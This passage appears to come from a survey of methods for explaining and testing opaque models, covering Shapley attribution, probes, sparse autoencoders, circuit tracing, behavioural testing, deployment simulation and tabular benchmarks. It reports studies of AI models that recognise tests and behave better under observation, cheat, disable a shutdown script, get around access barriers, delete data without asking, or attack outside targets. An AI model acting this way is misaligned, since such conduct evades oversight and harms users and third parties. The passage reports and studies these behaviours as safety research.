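
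### Language models

The same methods can explain a language model's answer by estimating how much parts of the prompt contributed to it. The developer removes or replaces some words, runs the model again and measures how much the answer changes, for example in the probability of a particular reply. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses this approach to measure the influence of individual words on closed models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. It describes two existing tools, TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for the small pieces of text that a model reads, and ConceptX, which estimates the contributions of whole concepts. In finance, *Shapley in Context* (2026) recommends Shapley values with a fixed baseline for managing the risks of models that read text, because the resulting contributions follow rules that experts in the field expect to hold.

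Exact calculation is impractical for long prompts, since 100 words form about 10^30 different sets. Developers can instead sample the sets or divide the prompt into fewer, larger parts. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) divides the instructions for a language-model agent into five components, which form only 32 combinations, few enough to test them all. The components interfered with one another, and the interference reversed between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Developers who have explained the smaller version of a model therefore have to repeat the analysis before releasing the larger one.

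Language models also usually generate their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine which of Shapley's guarantees still hold under this randomness and find that it depends on how the developer does the calculation. Saving one answer for each combination and reusing it makes the credits add up again, but the credits then describe the answers that happened to come up. Averaging over repeated runs is more informative but takes more computation. With 20 runs for each of the 32 combinations, explaining the agent's behaviour on a single task takes 640 runs.

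## The view that networks must be explained from their internal workings

A Shapley value measures how much a word in the prompt contributed to a language model's answer, but it doesn't show how the model used that word. Some researchers consider this too shallow for large networks. Two networks can give the same answers on every test, compute them differently, and then behave differently on inputs that nobody tested. These researchers want to explain a network from its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, and call their field *mechanistic interpretability*. The work requires access to the network's internals (white-box access), so outsiders can rarely do it on a company's closed model. It usually leaves the trained network unchanged, although some researchers train new networks to be easier to interpret.

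Suppose a language model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It may have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it may have first identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas. A method that deletes words from the prompt will probably rate "Dallas" and "capital" as important in both cases. But a model that relies on memorised sentences is more likely to fail when the question names an obscure town.

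This argument depends on how many of the possible inputs developers can test, because two networks that give the same outputs in testing can differ only on inputs that weren't tested. With the pneumonia data, a developer could at least vary each of the 46 features in turn. A language model accepts any text, so developers have to guess which inputs might expose a fault.

### Amodei's case for looking inside

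The best-known statement of this view is Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, points out that nobody programs a language model's individual behaviours. He compares training a model to growing a plant, since developers set the conditions and a mechanism emerges.

Amodei's main worry is deceit. Developers may not detect it by talking to a model, because a deceitful model may behave well while they are watching. He compares this method to asking people whether they are terrorists. He makes a similar point about jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but seeing the model's internals might let them block jailbreaks systematically.

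Amodei wants something like a brain scan for models, and expects such scans to become a key part of testing the most capable ones. He said Anthropic's goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but he himself would "bet strongly" only on a reliable scan within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). He feared that very powerful AI would arrive first.

He is right that good behaviour in tests can't rule out a hidden fault. Whether examining the network's internals can rule one out depends on the available techniques.

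### Probes and concept vectors

A neural network is made of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer's *m* output numbers, called activations, define a point in a space with *m* dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in that space.

A *linear probe* tests whether a layer's activations contain a particular piece of information. The analyst runs the network on labelled examples, such as French and English sentences, records the activations **a** for each, and trains a logistic regression on them:

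P(concept present) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(**w**·**a** + *b*))

If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain the information. The probe's accuracy is only correlational evidence, because the network may not use that information. In the pneumonia network, a probe could probably detect asthma in the first layer because asthma was one of the inputs, even if the later layers did not use it.

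Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed *TCAV* (testing with concept activation vectors), which also tests whether an image network's output responds to a concept. They objected that a saliency map covers only one picture and doesn't let analysts choose which concept to test. With TCAV, an analyst collects a few dozen pictures of, say, striped things, along with some random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations. The *concept activation vector* **v** is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped pictures.

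The analyst then calculates how the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. This is a *directional derivative*:

S(*x*) = ∇*g*(**a**) · **v**

Here *g* is the zebra score as a function of the activations **a** that picture *x* produces. If a layer has only two activations, the gradient is (2, −1) and **v** is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. S is positive, so moving the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

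Even random pictures produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They accept the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In two widely used networks, the method confirmed that stripes matter for zebras and red for fire engines. The vectors can also reveal associations. When the team sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes.

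A TCAV score comes closer to a causal claim than a probe does, but it describes only the effect of very small changes. *Best of both worlds* (2021) points out that a large derivative does not measure how much a concept contributed to the decision. Sundararajan and colleagues developed integrated gradients because ordinary gradients have the same weakness.

The scores are also unstable. Schnoor, Said and Tiomoko (2026), in *α-TCAV*, attribute this to counting only the sign of S. An S of 0.001 counts as much as an S of 10, and a tiny change in the vector can make the smaller one negative. They replace the count with a smooth function. This doesn't solve the problem of correlated concepts, which *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes for both probes and concept vectors. If most of the striped pictures show animals on grass, the vector will partly represent grass. *On The Variability of Concept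 Activation Vectors* (2025) cites evidence that the vector's direction also varies with the layer and with the concept's position in the picture.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors can find only the concepts an analyst thought to test, so the pneumonia team couldn't have used them to discover what else its networks had learned. One alternative is to examine what activates each *neuron*, the unit that produces a single activation. Researchers found neurons in image networks that detected cars or wheels, but according to Amodei, most neurons in language models responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

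The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction instead of a neuron. Two neurons can represent three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0)  code = (−0.5, 0.87)  law = (−0.5, −0.87)

A reading of −0.5 on the first neuron could mean code or law, so that neuron has no clear meaning by itself. Even the reading (−0.5, 0.87) from both neurons is ambiguous. It could be code at strength 1, or code at strength 2 with French and law at strength 1 each, since equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. If only a few concepts are present at a time, code alone is more plausible.

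A *sparse autoencoder* uses this assumption to learn the directions without labels. It is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. It converts **a** into a much longer list **z**, consisting mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds **a** from that list:

**z** = ReLU(W**a** + **b**)

**â** = Σⱼ *z*ⱼ**d**ⱼ + **c**

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each **d**ⱼ is a learned direction, called a *feature* in this field, and *z*ⱼ is its strength. Training minimises the average of

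‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ Σⱼ |*z*ⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises the total strength of the features. In the example, both answers reconstruct the activations perfectly, but their strengths add up to 1 and 4. With λ = 0.1 the penalties are 0.1 and 0.4, so training favours code alone. Without the penalty, both answers would have the same loss.

Real autoencoders are much larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for a layer with 2,304 activations, and allowed between 80 and 320 of them to be active at a time. To label a feature, researchers read the passages of text on which it is most active. When there are millions of features, they ask a language model to write the labels, then check whether another model can use a label to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

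### From an activation to a causal effect

A list of features doesn't show how the network gets from one to the next. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method for tracing these steps. Language models contain attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. The team trained a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the MLP layers using sparse features. Replacing the MLP neurons with these features produces a more readable "replacement model".

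For each prompt, the team copies the original model's attention patterns and adds correction terms, called error nodes, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output. They can then draw a graph of how the features affect one another:

influence of feature *s* on feature *t* = *z*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

If a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "Texas" feature, it adds 1.5 to the sum that determines whether "Texas" becomes active. The full graph can have millions of connections. Removing the least influential parts typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten but loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

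In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to the Dallas question, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They recorded the model's activations on the prompt and converted them into features. They labelled each feature by reading other texts that activated it, and grouped features with related meanings. A group active on text about Texas gets the label "Texas". So far, this shows that the features correlate with a topic, and the label is a person's description of that correlation.

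Descriptions of features based on sample texts can be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they thought, based on sample texts, that one feature meant "the sum ends in 5". It responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They could correct the label because they were able to plot the feature's activity for every pair of numbers below 100. Such a complete plot is impossible for a concept like "harmful request".

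In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" activated "Texas", which combined with "capital" to activate "say Austin". A shortcut also contributed to the answer. This was a hypothesis about the original model, which may work differently from the replacement model that the graph describes.

To test such a hypothesis, researchers change the original model's activations while it runs. *Ablation* removes a component, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average. *Patching* replaces the activation with one from another prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger version of ablation, pushing features to a negative multiple of their original strength. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with "California" features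 from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Replacing Texas with California in the model's intermediate step changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento, so that step has a causal effect on the answer to this prompt. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have had this effect. The test doesn't show how often the model reasons this way, or that the labelled features capture everything involved.

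Strengthening a feature supports a weaker conclusion. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to cheat on a test when researchers increased the activations associated with desperation. Those activations can evidently cause cheating, but the model may cheat for other reasons when nobody intervenes. Ablation can instead make a component look less important than it is, because other parts of the network may compensate for its removal, an effect called *self-repair*.

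### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even those explanations cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose their published examples from the successes.

Attention causes some of the failures. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended, with three dates to choose from, it correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to the letter B beside the right date, but didn't explain how the model had picked that date. The original method copies attention patterns without explaining them, and in this case the important computation happened in those patterns. The team has since extended the method to attention, though many questions remain open. In another example, the model refused a scrambled request for malware, but the team couldn't trace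 why because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. This is worrying for pre-deployment analysis because unusual prompts are often the ones a developer most wants to understand.

A replacement model can also match the original's activations on its training data and still work differently on other inputs. Researchers in this field raise the same objection to judging networks by their outputs. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by changing features in both models. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but differed more over further layers.

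Other groups can now check such results. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing circuits in open models, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Whether the features belong to the model or the tool

The most serious objection is that a sparse autoencoder's features may reflect the autoencoder more than the network it is supposed to explain. Amodei accepts that the features are incomplete. Anthropic found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

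Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, although their reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. They found the most common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. Missing rare features is a serious weakness when checking a model before release, because dangerous behaviour may also be rare.

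The team then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. These versions scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels written by a language model fit the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output.

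The experiment shows that high scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts, but it does not show that the trained features are meaningless. In one of the handicapped versions, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of only 0.8 or more with its random starting point. That leaves room for a component of 0.6 in another direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a nearly random feature can match a real concept almost thirty times better than chance. The last comparison also limits what interventions can prove, because a direction can change the output in the expected way without being a natural unit of the network's computation.

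The near-tie may reflect flaws in the tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests and found that two sometimes gave autoencoders worse scores the longer they trained. Even the most reliable test distinguished poorly between similar autoencoders. But Korznikov and colleagues did not use the two worst tests, so Chanin's results don't explain away the near-tie. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility". An analyst could therefore train a second autoencoder that works just as well and get a different list of features.

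The Dallas experiment partly withstands this objection, because the model did output "Sacramento", whatever the true units of its computation are. A developer testing a specific hypothesis may need only a direction with the predicted effect, but a complete inventory of what the model has learned requires the right features.

### How much understanding to aim for

By late 2025, some leading researchers had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, including Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which explained its decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarised him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

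The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mostly by how well they reconstructed activations, and later decided that this had taught it little. It had expected probes built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It still values autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but for a known question it recommends collecting relevant examples. It now measures progress on *proxy tasks*, concrete problems in today's models that resemble those it expects in future ones.

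Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers made a *steering vector* for this recognition from the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts. Subtracting it while the model ran raised the rate to about 8%. This result strongly supports the claim that behaviour in tests can mislead, without requiring a full account of the network. The 8% figure is less certain, because the subtraction might have side effects. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail.

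The DeepMind team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve examining the model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script in an experiment, the team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability research has to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, the field will lose the work that produces understanding. In December 2025, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that developers who know why a safety method works can better predict whether it will work on later models, which may be very different. As a sign of progress,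 he compares a 2022 circuit, which needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour, with his group's newer circuits, which explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The newer results are limited to small networks trained to be readable.

Gao admits that the strictest measures he and his colleagues can devise give every existing technique a score of zero. A commenter on his essay doubted that full understanding is possible, because nobody can keep every detail of a large model in mind. The commenter argued that even a perfect answer to one question would require proof that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it.

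## The view that behavioural tests matter more than explanations

Even if nobody ever understands every detail of a large network, developers can measure what it does. Some researchers think the decision to release a model should rest on these measurements. They regard explanations as optional and sometimes misleading.

### The comparison with medicines

The ethicist Alex John London argued for this view in 2019 by comparing opaque models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors knew from experience that both drugs helped.

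Plausible theories, however, have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer and died more often than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

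London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, careful testing is a better guide than an explanation. Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it leads to missed diagnoses and needless further tests. He says a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for that harm.

He wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks developers have tested it on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test the model on data from varied settings, look for situations where it fails, and compare it with current care in trials that measure patients' health. After release, they should keep checking its accuracy as medical practice changes. By this standard, the problem in the pneumonia case was the model's planned use.

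The comparison with drugs is a good argument for testing, but a weaker one for doing without explanations. The pneumonia team found the asthma pattern by reading a rule, whereas a clinical trial might have revealed it through patients' deaths. A drug is also the same substance in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local equipment and record-keeping. A retrained model is in effect a new drug, so the old trial may no longer apply.

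### The charge that explanations mislead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) are among the critics of explanations in health care. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explainable AI in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They describe the critics' main concerns, which are that explanation techniques may be unreliable and that guidelines and standards should perhaps not include them.

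One worry is that explanations create false confidence. According to a summary in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations reveal little about an opaque model's logic but leave people thinking they understand it better. The researchers call this "ersatz understanding". *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical decision systems, adds that doctors may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. It also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

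Most of this concerns doctors using a model at work. A developer has time to check an explanation against the model, but a developer who doesn't can be misled just as easily.

### Testing by group, site and capability

Developers who score each subgroup separately need enough cases in every group. A group that makes up 5% of a 1,000-case test set has only 50 cases. A model that is truly 90% accurate for that group could easily score from about 82% to 98% on those cases.

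Developers also test on data from sites that contributed nothing to training. If they pool records from three hospitals and set aside a random fifth for testing, the test cases reflect the same scanners, forms and habits as the training cases. Holding out all of one hospital's records removes this overlap. The X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable" might do worse at a hospital whose images carry no such label. Developers could tell from the lower score that something was wrong, but not what the problem was.

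Both kinds of test use cases that somebody happened to collect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed writing new ones. Ribeiro had earlier helped invent LIME, but this method, *CheckList*, needs no explanations. It borrows from software testing. Developers list the capabilities a language task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and try to write three types of test for each. The examples below come from Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative, as it stood in 2019.

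| Type of test | Example | Expected result | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality (simple cases with known answers) | "I didn't love the food." | Negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance (a change that should not matter) | Replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | Same judgement | 20.8% |
| Directional (a change with a predictable effect) | Add "You are lame." to a tweet | No more positive than before | 34.6% |

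A developer can produce many test cases quickly by writing a template with gaps for the negation, the verb and the noun, and having software fill in every combination. Invariance and directional tests also work on unlabelled real texts, because they only compare the model's outputs before and after a change to the text.

An ordinary test score can miss many failures, as these now dated results show. Two research models classified film-review sentences containing negation with accuracies of 91.5% and 93.9%. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the models on sentences with a neutral remark between the negation and the praise, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." The models failed on 74.0% and 30.2% of these sentences, respectively.

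Templates can also test how a model treats different subgroups. When asked who is a doctor after sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", a question-answering model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time.

A Microsoft team spent about five hours using CheckList on its own commercial model, which it had already tested thoroughly, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those with a list of capabilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had the template software found 6.2. The groups were small, but most of the gain seems to have come from telling people what kinds of things to test.

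### How developers test current models

Developers of current language models still write tests for particular behaviours, but many of these tests now cover long tasks in which the model uses software tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers help with weapons, hacking, harmful requests and hidden malicious instructions, among other risks. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the model in a workplace task just after it has met a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wrote this test after it finished training Astra, so the test could not have been part of that training.

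Scores on difficult, specially written cases do not show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI therefore developed *deployment simulation*, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, delete the last response and have the new model write its own. They then count the bad responses to produce a forecast, which they can check against real use after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the forecasts for GPT-5 models got the direction of change right 92% of the time.

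The method is harder to apply when a model uses tools, because the files and services it used may have changed since the original run. For Astra, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses. Across 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, an automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 of Sol's. An AI judge compared Astra's simulated runs with the original ones and mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would produce a rate of 50%, so the simulation was fairly realistic.

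### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best evidence that people can validate an opaque system by its results comes from a Swedish trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports the main results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read a mammogram and helped them spot cancers. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the system as Transpara 1.7.0.

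| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in detection was statistically significant and held across ages and levels of breast density. The first and last rows imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness, so the number of cancers found between screenings, the trial's main measure, also matters. That number was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target of showing that AI did not raise the number by more than 20%, but it did not show that AI reduced it.

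Nobody needed to explain the network to obtain these results. However, the trial tested radiologists working with AI, and at least one radiologist still read each mammogram, so it provides little evidence of how the system would perform alone. Such trials are also slow. Enrolment began in April 2021 and the main results appeared almost five years later, by which time many developers would have replaced their model.

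### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model passes every one of *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results is the one that gives this chance a value of 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This value of *p* is the 95% upper bound. With 3,000 tests it is about 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses.

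| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures allowed in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound assumes that the tests are independent, and tests written from templates often aren't. If 3,000 sentences come from 30 templates and the model treats all sentences from the same template alike, the developer has effectively run 30 tests. The upper bound is then 9.5%.

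The tests must also resemble real use. OpenAI planted a tempting but off-limits target in very difficult hacking exercises, and Astra never attacked it. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a different simulation in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as submitting harmful code to a public software project, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500. No one could have predicted either figure from OpenAI's test. OpenAI warns that finding no failures does not establish that the model will respect every limit elsewhere.

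Replaying real conversations makes tests more representative but still misses rare faults. According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), deployment simulation cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would appear 500 times in 100 million messages.

Defenders of testing can answer that an explanation usually gives no bound on the failure rate. They can also release a model gradually and monitor it, as regulators do with new drugs. This works well for visible, reversible faults but badly for a rare fault that does great harm the first time.

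### Cues that the test data share

A model that relies on a spurious cue will pass its tests if the test data contain the same cue, and a larger test set of the same kind only makes the result look more certain. Ribeiro and colleagues give this as one reason why accuracy on held-out data can overestimate performance in use.

The usual remedy is to test at other sites, which works if the cue is local, like a label that one hospital prints on its images, but not if every site has the same cue. The asthma pattern would probably have survived a test at other hospitals, since doctors there would also have treated asthmatics promptly. An invariance test can reveal a shared cue, but only if somebody thinks to vary it. Deployment simulation depends less on such guesses because users supply the situations, though somebody must still recognise a bad response. London proposes testing the decision itself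 in a trial, which works even if nobody suspects the cue but may expose patients to decisions based on it.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug in a trial, some language models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, can recognise a test and behave better when they do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran what amounts to an invariance test. peralice gave models a task that offered a chance to cheat, then added one line to the prompt telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

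Apollo Research ran into the same problem when it tested Astra for OpenAI. The model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence either way.

Replaying real conversations also helps make tests harder to distinguish from real use, but it doesn't solve the problem completely. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra's better record came only from recognising the test, though a model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

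Checking whether a model has recognised a test without saying so requires access to its internals. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema describes how Anthropic used interpretability tools on transcripts of its behavioural tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, an AI judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, outsiders can't tell how far to trust the test results.

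## How much accuracy interpretable models lose on tabular data

Developers can measure how much accuracy a readable model loses by testing it and an opaque model on the same cases. On tables of records, such as hospital or loan data, the loss is usually small compared with boosted decision trees. A good additive model loses about one percentage point of accuracy in classification (choosing between categories) and rather more in regression (predicting a number). The newest neural networks for tables have widened the gap in both.

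### Two studies of interpretable methods

In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared additive models with opaque ones and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Additive models could still be less accurate on average, even if they match opaque ones on some datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites the study as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, but notes that it concentrated on additive models and left out other interpretable models.

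*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares interpretable models on 216 real datasets from a public collection, 137 for regression and 79 for classification with two possible answers. It tests nine methods for regression and seven for classification, including four used for both. The methods include linear formulas, decision trees, GOSDT, EBMs and *symbolic regression*, which searches for a mathematical expression that fits the data. The researchers removed artificial datasets because many came from exact physical equations, which would favour any method able to reproduce an equation.

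In regression, the interpretable methods ranked similarly across datasets, with explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression at the top. Measurable properties of a dataset also predicted fairly well which method would do better on it. In classification, the methods' results overlapped heavily, their ranking changed between datasets, and the same properties didn't help predict which would do better. A developer who wants a readable classifier therefore has to try several methods, even though sparse ones such as GOSDT are slow to train.

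The study included no opaque models, so it can't show how much accuracy any of these methods loses compared with opaque ones. An EBM can be one of the best readable methods for regression and still be far less accurate than the best opaque one, as the next results roughly suggest.

### The TabArena leaderboard

TabArena is a public leaderboard that includes both EBMs and opaque models. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, artificial data, tables derived from images, and tasks where a random split into training and test cases would be inappropriate. The remaining tables have 500 to 250,000 training rows.

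They run most methods with default settings and with 200 random alternatives. A "tuned" entry uses the settings that did best on validation data, and a "tuned and ensembled" entry takes a weighted average of models with different settings. The leaderboard then ranks the entries by Elo rating, a system best known from chess. The difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of B − Elo of A)/400))

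A 400-point lead corresponds to winning on 91% of datasets. The scale assigns a rating of 1,000 to a random forest with default settings.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. LightGBM and CatBoost in the table below are programs that build boosted trees in sequence, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, like TabPFN.

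| Entry | Elo, all 51 datasets | Improvability | Elo, classification (38) | Elo, regression (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, default | 1,957 | 4.4% | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 17.1% | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| CatBoost, default | 1,361 | 17.6% | 1,377 | 1,409 |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 20.6% | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| EBM, default | 1,192 | 22.2% | 1,245 | 1,043 |
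| LightGBM, default | 1,184 | 21.3% | 1,185 | 1,233 |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 33.8% | 1,070 | 435 |

After tuning and ensembling, LightGBM leads the EBM by 156 points and should beat it on about 71% of datasets. Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by 703 points and should beat it on about 98%. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM are level, but this comparison makes the EBM look stronger than it is because LightGBM benefits unusually strongly from tuning. Default CatBoost should beat the default EBM on about 73% of datasets.

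Win rates show how often a method wins but not by how much. *Improvability* measures the size of the gap. For each dataset it is

(method's error − lowest error of any method) / method's error

and the leaderboard gives the average. If the lowest error on a dataset is 100, an improvability of 17.1% corresponds to an error of about 121 for LightGBM, and 20.6% to about 126 for the EBM. The EBM's error is therefore only about 4% higher, even though it loses seven times out of ten.

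TabArena uses AUC to score classification with two possible answers, so the error is 1 − AUC. Suppose the best method on a medical dataset reaches an AUC of 0.900. At the average improvability for classification, Kumo-Tabular would reach about 0.894, LightGBM 0.876 and the EBM 0.872. A hospital might well accept an AUC 0.004 lower than LightGBM's to be able to read its model, but it would have to consider more carefully whether to accept one 0.022 lower than Kumo-Tabular's.

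The gap is much wider in regression. Tuned LightGBM should beat the tuned EBM on about 89% of regression datasets, compared with 66% of classification datasets, and the EBM's typical error is about 7% higher than LightGBM's. The regression figures are rough because they come from only 13 datasets.

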